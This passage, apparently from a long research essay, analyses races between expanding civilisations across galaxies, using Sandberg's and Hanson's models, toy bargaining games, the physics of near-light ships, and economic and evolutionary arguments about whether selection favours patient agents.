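For a journey that now takes 100 years, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive about 55 years from now. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the journey takes about 20 years, because further improvements then save less time than they take to develop. Reaching Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in that time requires roughly a fifth of the speed of light. Heller does not predict that the trend will continue, and speeds cannot keep doubling as they approach the speed of light.

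Both results imply that groups racing between galaxies should wait until their technology has nearly stopped improving, because the journeys take so long. Sandberg concludes that competing groups might all wait until then, provided each expects the others to make the same calculation. But a group with few resources has reason to leave early in secret because, as he also shows, it would probably lose a race that started on equal terms.

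### Rivals who share a home

In Sandberg's basic case, two groups start from the same place at the same time, and the group with more resources wins everywhere. It sends ships of the same mass to the same destinations as the other group, and uses its extra energy to make them faster. At 99% of light speed, 1% more energy per ship raises the speed by less than 0.02%, but over the distance to the horizon that adds up to a lead of 2.7 million light-years. A head start of a few years or ordinary luck would not make up for that.

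The poorer group can try sending fewer, faster ships to the targets it wants most. If the richer group finds out, it can do the same and still get there first, though it has to give up some other targets for now. The poorer group therefore benefits from keeping its plans secret and unpredictable. Sandberg also expects dust and radiation to set a practical limit on speed. Once both groups reach that limit, extra energy no longer helps, and chance decides whose ship arrives first or fails on the way. Even then, the richer group can settle the safe targets and leave the risky ones to its rival.

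A common speed limit would help patient agents, because a pure expander couldn't travel faster just by caring more about expansion. However, heavier shielding raises the limit slightly, so whether the two end up equally fast depends on how many resources each is willing to put into shielding.

The poorer group can also gather resources nearby before heading for distant targets. Sandberg's example is a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and travels at 83% of light speed, so it arrives after 240 years. The other group would travel at only 55% of light speed and arrive after 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and then puts everything it has gathered into one dash, it can arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than 7 years gives it too little energy to win, and gathering for more than 40 years leaves the first group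 too far ahead.

The strategy works because the volume a group has settled grows with the cube of time, so a short detour can multiply its energy many times. The example leaves out the time needed to turn raw material into launch power, which Armstrong and Sandberg elsewhere put at about 40 years. A delay that long would turn the 26-year win into a loss, but it would hardly matter in a race of two million light-years. Sandberg also says the first group makes a major mistake by leaving the nearby stars unclaimed, since its faster ships could have taken them first.

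The groups' goals don't affect the outcome in these examples. A patient agent can gather resources first and dash later just as well as a pure expander can, and it wins if it starts with more resources.

The contest might also end before anyone leaves the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg described a plan to take apart the planet Mercury, in which solar collectors power the mining of material for more collectors. The mining would take 31 years, and 99% of the material would come in the last four. Growing a hundredfold in four years means roughly tripling every year. During that period, a group one year behind has about a third of the leader's capacity, and a group four years behind has about a hundredth. The leader could use its advantage to stop the others from launching anything, or it could build collectors closer to the Sun and block the sunlight to theirs.

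If it did, the tiny penalties that Shulman worried about would not matter, because only one agent would send out ships. I find this fairly persuasive for factions of a single civilisation, although it assumes that the leader is willing to attack and that nobody notices in time to copy or stop it. A pure expander would have no built-in advantage in this phase unless it started sooner, for example by skipping precautions that a patient agent would take. Even a head start of a few months would matter while capacity is tripling every year.

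### First come, first served

All of these results assume that the first agent to arrive gets everything at the destination. This assumption is unfavorable to the slower agent, particularly if the destination is a galaxy. Crossing a galaxy like the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years even at light speed, so a second agent that arrived soon after the first would find most of the galaxy's stars still unclaimed.

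Suppose the two agents land 10,000 light-years apart in the same galaxy, the slower one 1,000 years later, and both then spread at nearly light speed. This is the late-start problem on a smaller scale, and the latecomer gets more than 40% of the stars. If the first to arrive took the whole galaxy, the latecomer would get none. An agent that lags by centuries could therefore do nearly as well as its rival, as long as agents claim stars one at a time and the first to arrive can't keep others out of the galaxy.

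Exclusive claims also help the slower agent by letting it keep whatever it reaches first. If the faster agent could take those places later, the shares calculated here would describe only who held them when growth stopped.

The results also assume that the two agents cannot make a deal. They could agree before launch to take half the sky each, regardless of whose ships arrived first. An agent that was 1% slower would then lose about 3% of its half, however close together the two had started. But a pure expander that expects to win nearly everything has no reason to accept half. It might accept if the race looked close to even, or if the patient agent could threaten to stop it from launching. A patient agent that knows it is slower should therefore try to settle the division before either one launches.

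## How much would the race itself burn?

A patient agent could win half of the reachable universe and still end up with little if both sides used most of what they reached as fuel. The main reason to fear this is Hanson's 1998 model, in which selection at the frontier favours settlers who put everything they have into getting ahead.

### Life at the frontier

In the model, ships called seeds fly between oases, which are stars or other places with usable matter. The first seed to land at an empty oasis claims it and founds a colony. The colony's resources grow over time, and after s years it uses them to build new seeds. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to build. Many seeds fail on the way because of breakdowns or collisions with dust and cosmic rays.

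Let R(s) be the colony's resources after s years, C the cost of one seed, and A(x) the number of seeds a colony has to launch for one to survive, on average, over a distance x. The number of survivors it can expect is then

G = R(s) / (C × A(x)).

One generation takes T = s + x/v years, where v is the seeds' speed and s includes the time they need to stop. At the very front, where every oasis is still empty, colonists behave as if solving this problem:

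maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

In words, the front moves at the highest average speed that still leaves each colony at least one surviving descendant.

The race also leaves each colony with no more than one successor, on average. If colonies at the front regularly had two, some could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther and still have one. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would repeat until no colony at the front had extra successors to give up for speed.

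Suppose flights kill half of the seeds every 10 light-years, seeds travel at half light speed, and each colony can launch 1,024 of them 100 years after it is founded. If colonies send their seeds 50 light-years, 32 from each launch survive on average, and the frontier advances at a quarter of light speed. If they send them 100 light-years, only one survives on average, but the frontier advances at a third of light speed. After 3,000 years, the riskier strategy has reached 1,000 light-years and the safer one 750.

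If tougher seeds could fly twice as far for the same risk, the colony would need only 32 launches to cover those 100 light-years. It would therefore be willing to put up to 32 times as many resources into each seed.

Bad luck leaves some colonists behind, and others stay because they are tied to fixed equipment such as launchers. Both groups have inherited the preferences that won at the front, so they value a descendant more the closer it lands to the leading edge. Staying is worthwhile only while their colony grows fast enough to make up for falling further behind that edge. Once the main launch has used up whatever allowed fast growth, Hanson expects the stragglers to leave as soon as they can.

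### What the result depends on

The model needs quite a lot to be true:

- Settlers vary in what they value, and each colony can act on its own preferences.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and differences in the cost of defending a settled one don't matter.
- Waves of settlement start far enough apart for selection to do its work before they meet.
- Flights are short compared with the distance the wave has to cover, so it passes through a great many generations.
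- Technology has stopped improving, and the dust between oases is equally thick everywhere.
- Colonies care about the average number of descendants that land successfully, and don't mind risk.

The condition most likely to fail is probably that expansion takes many short flights. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a civilisation could reach every star in two or three stages, selection would have almost no opportunity to act.

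This makes patient agents less likely to turn into pure expanders along the way, but they may still face a rival that was a pure expander from the start. Hanson notes that his analysis might describe even the earliest colonists, if they already had the preferences that selection would later favour. A patient agent facing such a rival has to decide how much to burn in response, which depends on what it would gain by doing so.

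### Kindling and trunks

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* does not estimate what fraction of resources would burn, though its title can suggest that Hanson showed most would. The condition G = 1 means that a frontier colony spends everything it has gathered by the time it launches, which may be very little of what its star could eventually provide.

The Sun radiates about 7 trillionths of its mass in a century, so a colony that caught all of that light and used it for seeds would leave the star's mass almost unchanged. If the colony also consumed a planet the size of Mercury, it would use up about a sixth of a millionth of the system's mass. All the Sun's planets together make up little more than a thousandth of that mass.

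Hanson expected settlers at the frontier to leave a lot of resources behind. He compared the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks standing. He used the model to explain how settlers might have passed through our part of the galaxy without our noticing. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. On his account, projects such as collecting most of a star's light, or extracting its mass, may take too long to bring a benefit to people in a hurry.

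Slower waves might follow and burn some of what the first one left. If the first wave meets no rivals, a second wave that starts from the same place and travels at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume. Its colonists would have different preferences from those in the first wave, and some could be patient agents who want the trunks.

How much of a star would survive the race depends on how quickly a racer could burn it. A racer with a faster method than collecting starlight, perhaps feeding matter to small black holes and capturing the radiation they are expected to emit, could use the whole star to fuel its expansion. One participant in an online debate on the subject used to think that uncoordinated settlers would probably squander most of the galaxy, but after looking into it put the chance at about 30%. The same person thought nobody yet had a strong argument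 either way.

### What speed costs

The physics of fast travel allows a more direct estimate. Suppose an agent makes a fraction f of some stock of matter into ships, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. A ship of mass m needs (γ − 1)mc² of energy, where γ is the Lorentz factor. As *Space races* shows, balancing the energy gives γ = 1/f and a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²).

If half of the matter becomes ships, they travel at 87% of light speed. If a tenth does, they travel at 99.5%, and if a hundredth does, at 99.995%. Getting slightly closer to light speed therefore means having far fewer ships.

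If a civilisation without rivals only wants its last ship to arrive sooner, it can save matter by sending slower ships to nearby galaxies, which it has no reason to reach early. Sandberg calculates that 27% of the matter can then go into ships, even if the most distant ones travel at nearly light speed. In a race, this saving mostly disappears because rivals want the nearby galaxies too.

A ship also has to stop, and usually has to carry the fuel for that. With a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, a ship must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at γ = 2 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. With a fusion rocket, the same formula gives 64,000 times and 84 billion times. (Magnetic sails might replace some of the fuel, and on very long flights the expansion of space does part of the braking.)

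These are large multiples of very small payloads. One of the payloads that Sandberg considers weighs 30 grams, and he puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²². At γ = 3.7, or 96% of light speed, the mass of one Sun would be enough to send 54,000 tonnes of ships towards every one of them. (*Space races* gives a tenth of that, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

Suppose an agent wants to travel so fast that a rival could gain almost nothing by going faster. At γ = 39,000, its ships travel 3.3 parts in ten billion slower than light. If they held that speed to the horizon, a rival moving at the speed of light would arrive only five years earlier. A ship with a 30-gram payload and an ideal braking rocket would weigh 2.3 tonnes, and launching it would use up about 91,000 tonnes of matter. Sending one to every star would take 10²² times as much, which is about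 half the mass of the Sun.

There is a simple rule behind this. Let N be the number of ships, m the payload of each, and ε the fraction by which they fall short of light speed. When ε is small, the launch energy and the braking fuel each grow in step with γ, and ε is about 1/(2γ²). The total mass is therefore about

M = N × m / ε.

Halving the gap between a ship's speed and the speed of light doubles the amount it must burn. The table applies this to 10²² ships and also shows the largest payload in Sandberg's list, 500 tonnes.

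| Shortfall from light speed | Lag behind light at the horizon | Mass used, 30-gram payloads | Mass used, 500-tonne payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 154 million light-years | two-fifths of the Moon | a quarter of the Sun |
| 3.3 in ten billion | 5 light-years | half of the Sun | 7.6 million Suns |
| 1 in a trillion | 6 light-days | 150 Suns | 2.5 billion Suns |

Even the largest figure is about 1% of the stars in one big galaxy and roughly one part in four trillion of the stars within reach.

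The lags in the table are for ships that keep up their speed. If the ships coast, the lags grow. Sixty billion years from now, with most of the race over, a lag of 5 light-years would have grown to about 185. Making up that distance would take about 37 times as much mass, or 17 Suns for the small payloads.

A racer also has to gather the fuel before launching, and that takes time. If stars provide 0.004 solar systems' worth of matter per cubic light-year, the density in one of Sandberg's examples, the best plan for 30-gram payloads is to gather for about four and a half years. By then the racer has about one and a half Suns, and its ships will be a year and a half behind light at the horizon. Gathering for longer would cost more time than the extra speed saves. For 500-tonne payloads, the best plan is to gather for nearly 300 years and burn about 400,000 Suns. (This assumes that the racer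 spreads at nearly light speed and can use what it finds at once. If using it takes longer, it should settle for less.)

This limit also applies to a pure expander, at least if it wants to arrive first, because beyond a certain point burning more for speed makes it arrive later.

Sandberg also concludes, by a different route, that the resources used for speed are very small compared with the space it opens up. For ships of a given mass, the radius of the region an agent has to harvest grows only as the cube root of γ. A Lorentz factor of 100 million would require a radius just 464 times as large as γ = 2, which the solar system can easily supply. Once the heavier braking fuel is included, 30-gram payloads at γ = 100 million would take about 3 million Suns, all available within 600 light-years of home.

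### Heat and dust

Ships may be unable to survive such speeds. Space between the stars contains about 600,000 protons per cubic metre, which hit a fast ship as a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12. A needle of the same length, with a front of one square centimetre, would reach it at γ = 96. Temperature is proportional to the square root of γ, so at γ = 39,000 the needle would be at about 36,000 K, six times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

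Dust is the other danger. As a generous upper limit, a ship can survive a collision if the grain's kinetic energy is less than the energy that holds all the ship's molecules together. Sandberg takes a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram as a plausible hazard. At γ = 39,000 it would strike with the energy of 2,000 tonnes of TNT. The 2.3-tonne ship could withstand that grain only up to about γ = 690. A ship of 133 tonnes could in principle withstand it at full speed, which would raise the cost of the whole fleet from half a Sun to about 26. So money, so to speak, can solve the dust problem, but no amount of it obviously solves the heat. (The gas between galaxies is much thinner, though ships still have to get out of one galaxy and into another.)

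If heat limits everyone to about γ = 96, the race would burn less mass, and sending 30 grams to every star would take slightly less than the mass of the Earth. The race would also be more even, but only if the limit were almost the same for both sides. A ship that could reach γ = 96 would finish nearly 18,000 light-years ahead of one that reached 95, far enough to take almost everything from a close neighbour. The rivals would be competing to design better heat shields, and a patient agent has as much reason as anyone to design a good one.

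### More ships

Sandberg makes an exception for sending very many ships, which can use up any amount of resources. He thinks this could be rational in two situations.

The first is a dangerous route. If a ship meets one fatal grain on average, the sender needs about three ships for one to get through. With ten fatal grains it needs 22,000, and with fifty it needs about 5 × 10²¹. The number rises so fast that few routes fall in between, so a route is either safe enough for a few sturdy ships or needs swarms of the smallest ones, which take the least energy.

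The second is a race in which both sides have reached the top speed. Extra ships then act as lottery tickets. If all the ships are alike and leave together, each has the same chance of being first, so an agent that sends n_A ships against a rival's n_B wins the place with probability

n_A / (n_A + n_B).

The price of a ship does nothing to limit the waste here. If ships are cheap, each side can just buy more of them.

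People in the same online debate disagreed about how much this matters. One view was that an agent can send a huge number of ships at close to top speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more gains nothing. The reply was that even if extra speed stops helping, more colony ships and armed escorts might still secure a larger share.

For colony ships alone, the first view seems right. Suppose accidents delay each ship by 1,000 years on average, as in the earlier example. With 365,000 ships, the luckiest would be about a day late. At γ = 96, sending these ships would take about 200,000 tonnes of matter, a negligible fraction of a star's mass. Sending more would shrink the lead from days to hours and then to seconds, and landing a few seconds before a rival doesn't secure anything. The outcome then depends on who can build faster or fight better.

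Escorts are harder to dismiss. If both sides arrive at a star on the same day and the larger force takes it, each has reason to send more force as long as the star is worth more than the resources this uses. How far they escalate depends on whether a small garrison can hold off a large fleet, which also matters after growth has ended.

Ships that refuel in flight could also waste a great deal. Matter in space is almost at rest, so a ship that collects it must bring it up to speed by throwing something backwards. Even with a perfect engine, a ship that holds its speed can keep only a fraction γ(1 − v/c) of what it collects, which is 58% at half light speed and 7% at 99%. If fleets grew by collecting matter along the way, most of it would end up as exhaust. Ships can't easily do this with stars, though, and a detour quickly cancels the benefit of extra speed. A ship at 99.9% of light speed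 arrives later than one flying straight at 99% if its route is more than 0.9% longer.

### Racing for a second galaxy

The person who argued for escorts offered a toy game to show how large the waste could be. Two players each own half of galaxy 1, and they compete for galaxy 2 by burning some of what they have. If A burns a and B burns b, A wins a/(a + b) of galaxy 2. A therefore ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

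If A burns slightly more, it loses that amount from galaxy 1 and gains b/(a + b)² times as much in galaxy 2. A should stop when the loss equals the gain, at b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same choice, so a = b = 0.25. Each player burns half of its holdings to win half of galaxy 2, and ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had split galaxy 2 evenly without burning anything, each would have ended with a whole galaxy.

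If B is a pure expander that burns its entire 0.5, the patient player's best reply is to burn about 0.21. The patient player then wins 29% of galaxy 2 and ends with 0.59.

| What happens | Patient player ends with | Other player ends with | Burned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient players agree not to burn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two patient players without an agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Patient player makes its best reply to a pure expander | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
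| Patient player copies the pure expander | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patient player stays out of the race | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Strategy-stealing gains the patient player nothing here, because copying the pure expander gives it the same result as staying at home. Even its best reply yields less than a tenth of a galaxy more than staying at home.

The game wastes 25% or 35% because the prize is about as large as what the players already own, so these figures aren't a forecast. Suppose instead that the players own one galaxy between them and 1,000 more become available at once. Both players then burn everything they have, and each wins 500. The race has used up one galaxy out of 1,001, and the patient player does as well as the pure expander.

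If the players compete for the same 1,000 galaxies one at a time, the race burns about 999 of them. This assumes that the pure expander burns all its holdings in every round and that the patient player makes its best reply as if that round were the last. The patient player never holds more than about 0.62 of a galaxy, and the pure expander finishes with about one. Two patient players without an agreement would do better, but they would still burn half of every new galaxy.

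So the number of rounds matters more than how ruthless the players are. Direct launches from home to every galaxy resemble the single large prize. Hanson's frontier, like any race in which each newly settled galaxy becomes a base for attacking the next, resembles the thousand small ones. A race with many rounds is more likely if ships can't survive very long flights, or if settlers along the way can turn stars into fuel quickly enough to overtake the ships that left first.

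The game probably exaggerates the waste in two ways. It lets players burn a whole galaxy in time for the next round, which could be impossible. It also assumes that burning twice as much counts for twice as much in the contest, however much both sides have already burned.

### What an agreement could save

Two patient players each lose a quarter of a galaxy because neither can trust the other to hold back. A binding agreement would prevent the entire loss, so both have a reason to agree to burn less. The "locust-like" rival that worries Carlsmith has no such reason.

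In the game, a pure expander that wants to hold as much as possible at the end would play exactly like a patient player. It would reluctantly burn 0.25 and would welcome an agreement. Only a rival that values consumption itself, or prefers growth now to growth later, would burn its whole 0.5.

Even that rival might accept a partial deal. Without one, it consumes about 1.21 galaxies, made up of the half galaxy it started with and the 0.71 it wins. The patient player ends with 0.59, having burned the remaining 0.21 in its own defence, which benefits nobody. If the patient player agreed not to race in return for a larger reserved share, they could divide the saving equally and end with 1.31 and 0.69. An agreement can save what the patient player would have burned, but the pure expander will still consume its own share.

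These terms aren't generous to the patient player. It started with half of galaxy 1 and ends up with about a third of the two galaxies together, because the rival would do better than the patient player if the talks failed.

Agents can also do worse in negotiations because they care about more outcomes than their rivals do. In another game from the debate, player A values winning at 3, a win by player B at 2, and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, then B. Each can concede, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

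B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, but conceding is worth 2, so A concedes. Neither takes the risk and nothing burns, but B wins because A minds ruin more than B does. A patient agent that saw nothing good in its rival's victory wouldn't have this weakness, but one with broad sympathies might, particularly when dealing with other patient agents whose goals it partly shares.

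Any agreement also has to last after the ships have left. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, and that the parties could waste a great deal if they lose contact before settling good ground rules. The parties would have to build the terms into the ships before launch, in a form that the other side could check.

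## When should a patient agent stop racing?

Even without an agreement, a patient agent has a reason to stop burning resources at some point, because its only purpose in burning them is to end up with more.

Suppose a patient agent holds the mass of one star and can either keep it for conversion or burn it in the race. Let M be the number of stars that burning it would add, on average, to the agent's final stock for conversion, beyond what the agent would have won anyway. Burning uses up the star itself, so the agent should burn it if M is greater than 1 and keep it if M is less than 1.

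Shulman imagined Locusts taking whole solar systems apart for a one-in-10-trillion chance of getting a ship to the frontier. A patient agent should copy them only if success would gain it more than 10 trillion systems, or about 40 large galaxies. Success could bring that many early in the race, but near the end too few systems are left to claim.

The toy game about a second galaxy shows how the best amount to burn changes as the prize shrinks. If the prize is P galaxies instead of one and the rival burns b, the best amount for the patient player to burn is

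a = √(Pb) − b.

If the rival burns half a galaxy competing for a prize, the patient player should burn half a galaxy when the prize is two galaxies, 0.21 of a galaxy when it is one, and nothing when it is half a galaxy or less. The patient player therefore stops competing before the prizes run out and leaves the last ones to a rival that doesn't mind the waste.

(The agent needn't convert a star as soon as it stops racing with it. It may be able to do more with the same energy in a colder universe.)

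### Places that can stop early

M depends on where the star is, because help sent from far behind may never catch up with the frontier. If the frontier moves at speed v, a message sent after it at light speed gains on it at only c − v, and the stretching of space limits the total gain. Write H(t) for the comoving distance that light leaving at time t can ever cover. A settlement can affect the frontier only if it is less than

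(1 − v/c) × H(t)

behind it.

On Ord's figures, H is 16.5 billion light-years today, so for a frontier moving at 99% of light speed the limit is 165 million light-years. After 30 billion years it is about 30 million, and after 60 billion about 5 million. By the first of those dates, more than 99% of the space the agent has settled is too far back to affect the frontier at all. (This assumes that the leading ships keep up their speed. Help can reach coasting ships from farther behind.)

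These regions may still need resources for defence, or for claiming stars that the first ships passed by. But no resources they use can help the frontier, so they can start converting while it is still moving. Hanson likewise reasoned in his 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, that once technology stops improving, colonists lose influence over the frontier as they fall farther behind it.

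Shulman was thinking mainly about places that agents reach late. He expected patient agents to burn resources too at first, whenever this made them noticeably faster, because they could eventually convert more. As the reachable universe fills, each new settlement can help claim fewer places. The last settlements can't help claim any, so a patient agent has no reason to burn them.

Taken literally, this protects very little. When ships travelling at nearly light speed have reached half of all the galaxies, a new settlement at the frontier still has, by Ord's count, roughly 100 million unclaimed galaxies within reach. The expected number of unclaimed galaxies within reach falls below one only in the outermost 0.14% of the reachable universe.

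Shulman also thought that patient agents could cut back on wasteful boosts well before the end. His claim must rest on diminishing returns. Even if 100 million galaxies are left to win, M is below 1 if burning another star wins hardly any more of them. That is plausible because fast ships take few resources, at least if the racers don't start competing with armed escorts.

### Hanson's reply

In a comment replying to Shulman, Hanson largely accepted the argument. He agreed that a group that controls much of the frontier at the start can control much of what remains unburned at the end. But he added that the group must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its oases only once they are too far behind the frontier to make a difference. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different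 problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Hanson also pointed him to a discussion of "staying behind" in the 2008 chapter. There, Hanson describes a wave of colonists about a million years from now, and estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. As in his earlier model, colonists who fall behind the front mostly try to get back to it.

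However, a lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources at places far behind the front and still keep up for a long time. If a few colonists stay at every oasis after the main launch, they soon develop all of them. If they stay at only a few, they need somewhat longer, because they first have to send seeds to their deserted neighbours. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis is much cheaper than conquering it, so the first to stay can keep the region. Each lineage's share of the region then depends on

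its share of the frontier × the fraction of oases where it leaves settlers.

Suppose patient lineages make up 40% of the frontier and leave settlers at one oasis in ten, while other lineages leave them at one in a thousand. The patient lineages would then get about 98.5% of the region.

That is a much better result than an even split, but it requires rivals who care only about the front. A rival that also wanted to hold territory would leave settlers too. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson expected the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. A lineage might end up with a region because of an unplanned quirk in how it launches its ships.

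Colonists who stay behind also enter a second race, because those who settle down earlier can claim more of the deserted oases nearby. An agent applying the stopping rule should therefore check whether a star that could add a little to the frontier might add more if used to settle the neighbourhood.

### How patient must the agent be?

So far the agent has not minded waiting. If it discounts the future at a rate r, a gain that arrives τ years from now counts for only e^(−rτ) of its size, and the agent should burn a star only if

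M × e^(−rτ) > 1.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about 0.005% of its size. Burning a star now would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than 20,000 others 1,000 years later.

We can also ask how long such an agent would keep expanding. Suppose it spreads at a constant speed and then converts everything at once. Before the stretching of space matters, its holdings grow with the cube of time, so it should stop at the time that maximises t³ × e^(−rt), which is

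t = 3/r.

An agent that discounts the future at 1% a year should expand for 300 years before converting, long enough to spread at most 300 light-years. An agent that expands for a billion years before converting needs a discount rate of no more than three billionths a year.

An impatient agent could convert its inner territory early and still send out a few ships that need few resources, but it would have no reason to send them. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, is worth less to it than a single atom today.

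Ordinary time preference therefore rules out a race between galaxies, and a steady risk of loss would too. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of losing everything it has gathered, that risk lowers the value of delayed gains as much as a 1% annual discount rate would.

### Which savers end up with the wealth?

Few people today are anywhere near this patient, but economists have found several ways in which selection could favour those who are.

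In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people discount the future less than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) derives this result for a competitive economy with one good, where households live forever, have fixed discount rates and cannot borrow against their future wages. In a steady state, the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient household, because at any higher rate that household would go on saving more. The other households have discount rates above the interest rate, so they spend all their capital and then live on their wages. This result applies only to the steady state, and impatient households may hold some capital for an indefinite time before the economy reaches it.

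When investments are risky, a patient agent also needs to invest well to outgrow its rivals. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarise their 1992 theorem about traders who follow rules for how much to save and what to buy. If only one trader uses the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader achieves this growth rate by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among assets in proportion to their true probabilities of paying out. The model assumes that traders can buy a separate asset for every possible event.

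In later work, they considered traders who choose whatever they expect to give them the most satisfaction. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index,

log β − I.

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader puts on satisfaction one period from now relative to today. I is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. If a trader thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, I is about 0.02 per toss, which is as harmful as discounting the future by an extra 2% between tosses.

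The satisfaction a trader gets from a given amount of consumption does not appear in the index. This depends on two conditions:

- Traders can bet on every event. Otherwise a trader who is wrongly optimistic may save more than one with correct beliefs, and drive that trader out.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If they keep growing fast enough, selection also favours traders whose satisfaction levels off more slowly as they consume more.

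Settlers racing between galaxies would not meet the first condition, because galaxies that have lost contact cannot trade. Finite resources help meet the second, although total holdings grow enormously before the race ends. All these models also assume property rights, so traders can gain wealth by saving and investing but not by robbery.

Selection through markets is slow as well. If both groups have accurate beliefs and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of consumption, a group that starts with 1% of the wealth and discounts the future by one percentage point less per year than the other needs about 460 years to own half. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take Mercury apart long before then. If the race starts that early, the first racers will be patient only if somebody designs them that way.

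### What biology selects for

Natural selection might also favour patience, even without a market. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows until its environment can support no more. In the model, the agents that survive selection act as if they were adding up the average wellbeing of present and future generations without discounting.

Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that the people natural selection favors save at whatever rate gives the highest steady consumption across generations. Their discount rate then matches the population's long-run growth rate. Hansson and Stuart use European population growth since 1500 to put that rate between zero and a few percent a year. Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the model predicts.

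If this result carried over to space, the favoured discount rate would keep falling. A civilisation whose size grows with the cube of time has a growth rate of 3/t, which is 1% a year after 300 years but only three billionths a year after a billion years. Further expansion is just worth waiting for when the discount rate equals this growth rate.

Sexual reproduction changes the result. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers assumed that people evolved to value benefits in proportion to how much they help to pass on their genes. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child a generation from now must be twice as large as the parent's sacrifice today to make up for it. This gives a discount rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about two billionths of the same benefit today.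 Natural selection therefore doesn't always produce an agent that could win a long race.

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to a mailing list, expected the longer time horizon to return once our descendants pass on information in other ways. He foresaw very patient agents that are cautious about risk. (He credits Hansson and Stuart with the halving per generation, but it matches Rogers's result.)

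### Patience without a love of expansion

An agent can patiently gather resources without valuing the gathering itself. Someone who wants to build happy lives in a billion years has the same reason to save now as someone who wants to build monuments then. If these two and a pure expander have equal discount rates, beliefs and abilities, selection for patience favours none of them. It works against an expander that would rather grow today than hold more at the end.

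Christiano's 2013 argument centers on the claim that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He argued that patient investors accumulate more wealth, that people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and that those who care about government a century from now will use their political power to shape it. After a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people would be those who had cared about that time all along, and preferences about one's own life would fade away.

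He then argued that this should make the future good, because people's preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic. If people bargained successfully, he expected a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps 10 times worse than his own, and probably not 1,000 times worse. This step needs much more than selection for patience, because it also depends on which patient goals exist at the start.

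A commenter asked why agents with stable goals should be able to survive alongside competitors whose goals drift or who plan only for the short term. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it can first win an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. The commenter clarified that the stable agents humans can build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs, even if one could survive as a sole ruler.

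Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, develops a longer critique. He first points out that fanatics can be patient too. In his model, a group's share x of the population changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄),

where f is how fast the group spreads its values and f̄ is the average for everyone. Suppose patient people with good values start at 1% and have f = 1.5, while fanatics start at 0.2% and have f = 1.8. Everyone else has f = 1. The first group rises to just over 20% and then declines as the fanatics take over. Crawford doesn't think any fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever, but he doesn't think well-meaning people would always spread faster either.

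This is a serious problem for Christiano's hope that the future will be good. It is less of a problem for the argument about pure expansion, because a fanatic with a plan for the distant future is still a patient agent and may have just as much reason to stop racing and convert.

Crawford's other objection is that caring about the future can make people hesitate. People who care about it responsibly know that the stakes are high, that the consequences are uncertain, and that their values might change if they thought longer. People with short-term goals may worry less about these things and take drastic steps that shape the future anyway. Patience itself doesn't cause the hesitation, since an agent could be patient and still act quickly. But an agent that is careful as well as patient could lose a lot if a nearby rival sets out while it is still thinking.

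## What is lost when resources are converted?

Suppose a patient agent ends the race with 49% of the reachable universe and a pure expander with 51%. If the patient agent converts its holdings at 90% efficiency, it gets about 44% of what it could have gotten from the whole reachable universe. At 10% efficiency, it gets 4.9%. The pure expander holds 51% in both cases, because a loss that happens only after the race hurts the patient agent without giving its rival any more resources.

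Conversion losses can affect the competition only if the patient agent acts on them before it ends. For instance, the agent might load its ships with conversion equipment. If this makes a ship 1% heavier and the launch energy stays the same, a ship that would have travelled at 99% of light speed ends up 2.7 million light-years behind at the horizon. Against a neighbour that started ten light-years away, the agent would then lose almost everything. It should instead send instructions, as Shulman proposed, and build the equipment on arrival.

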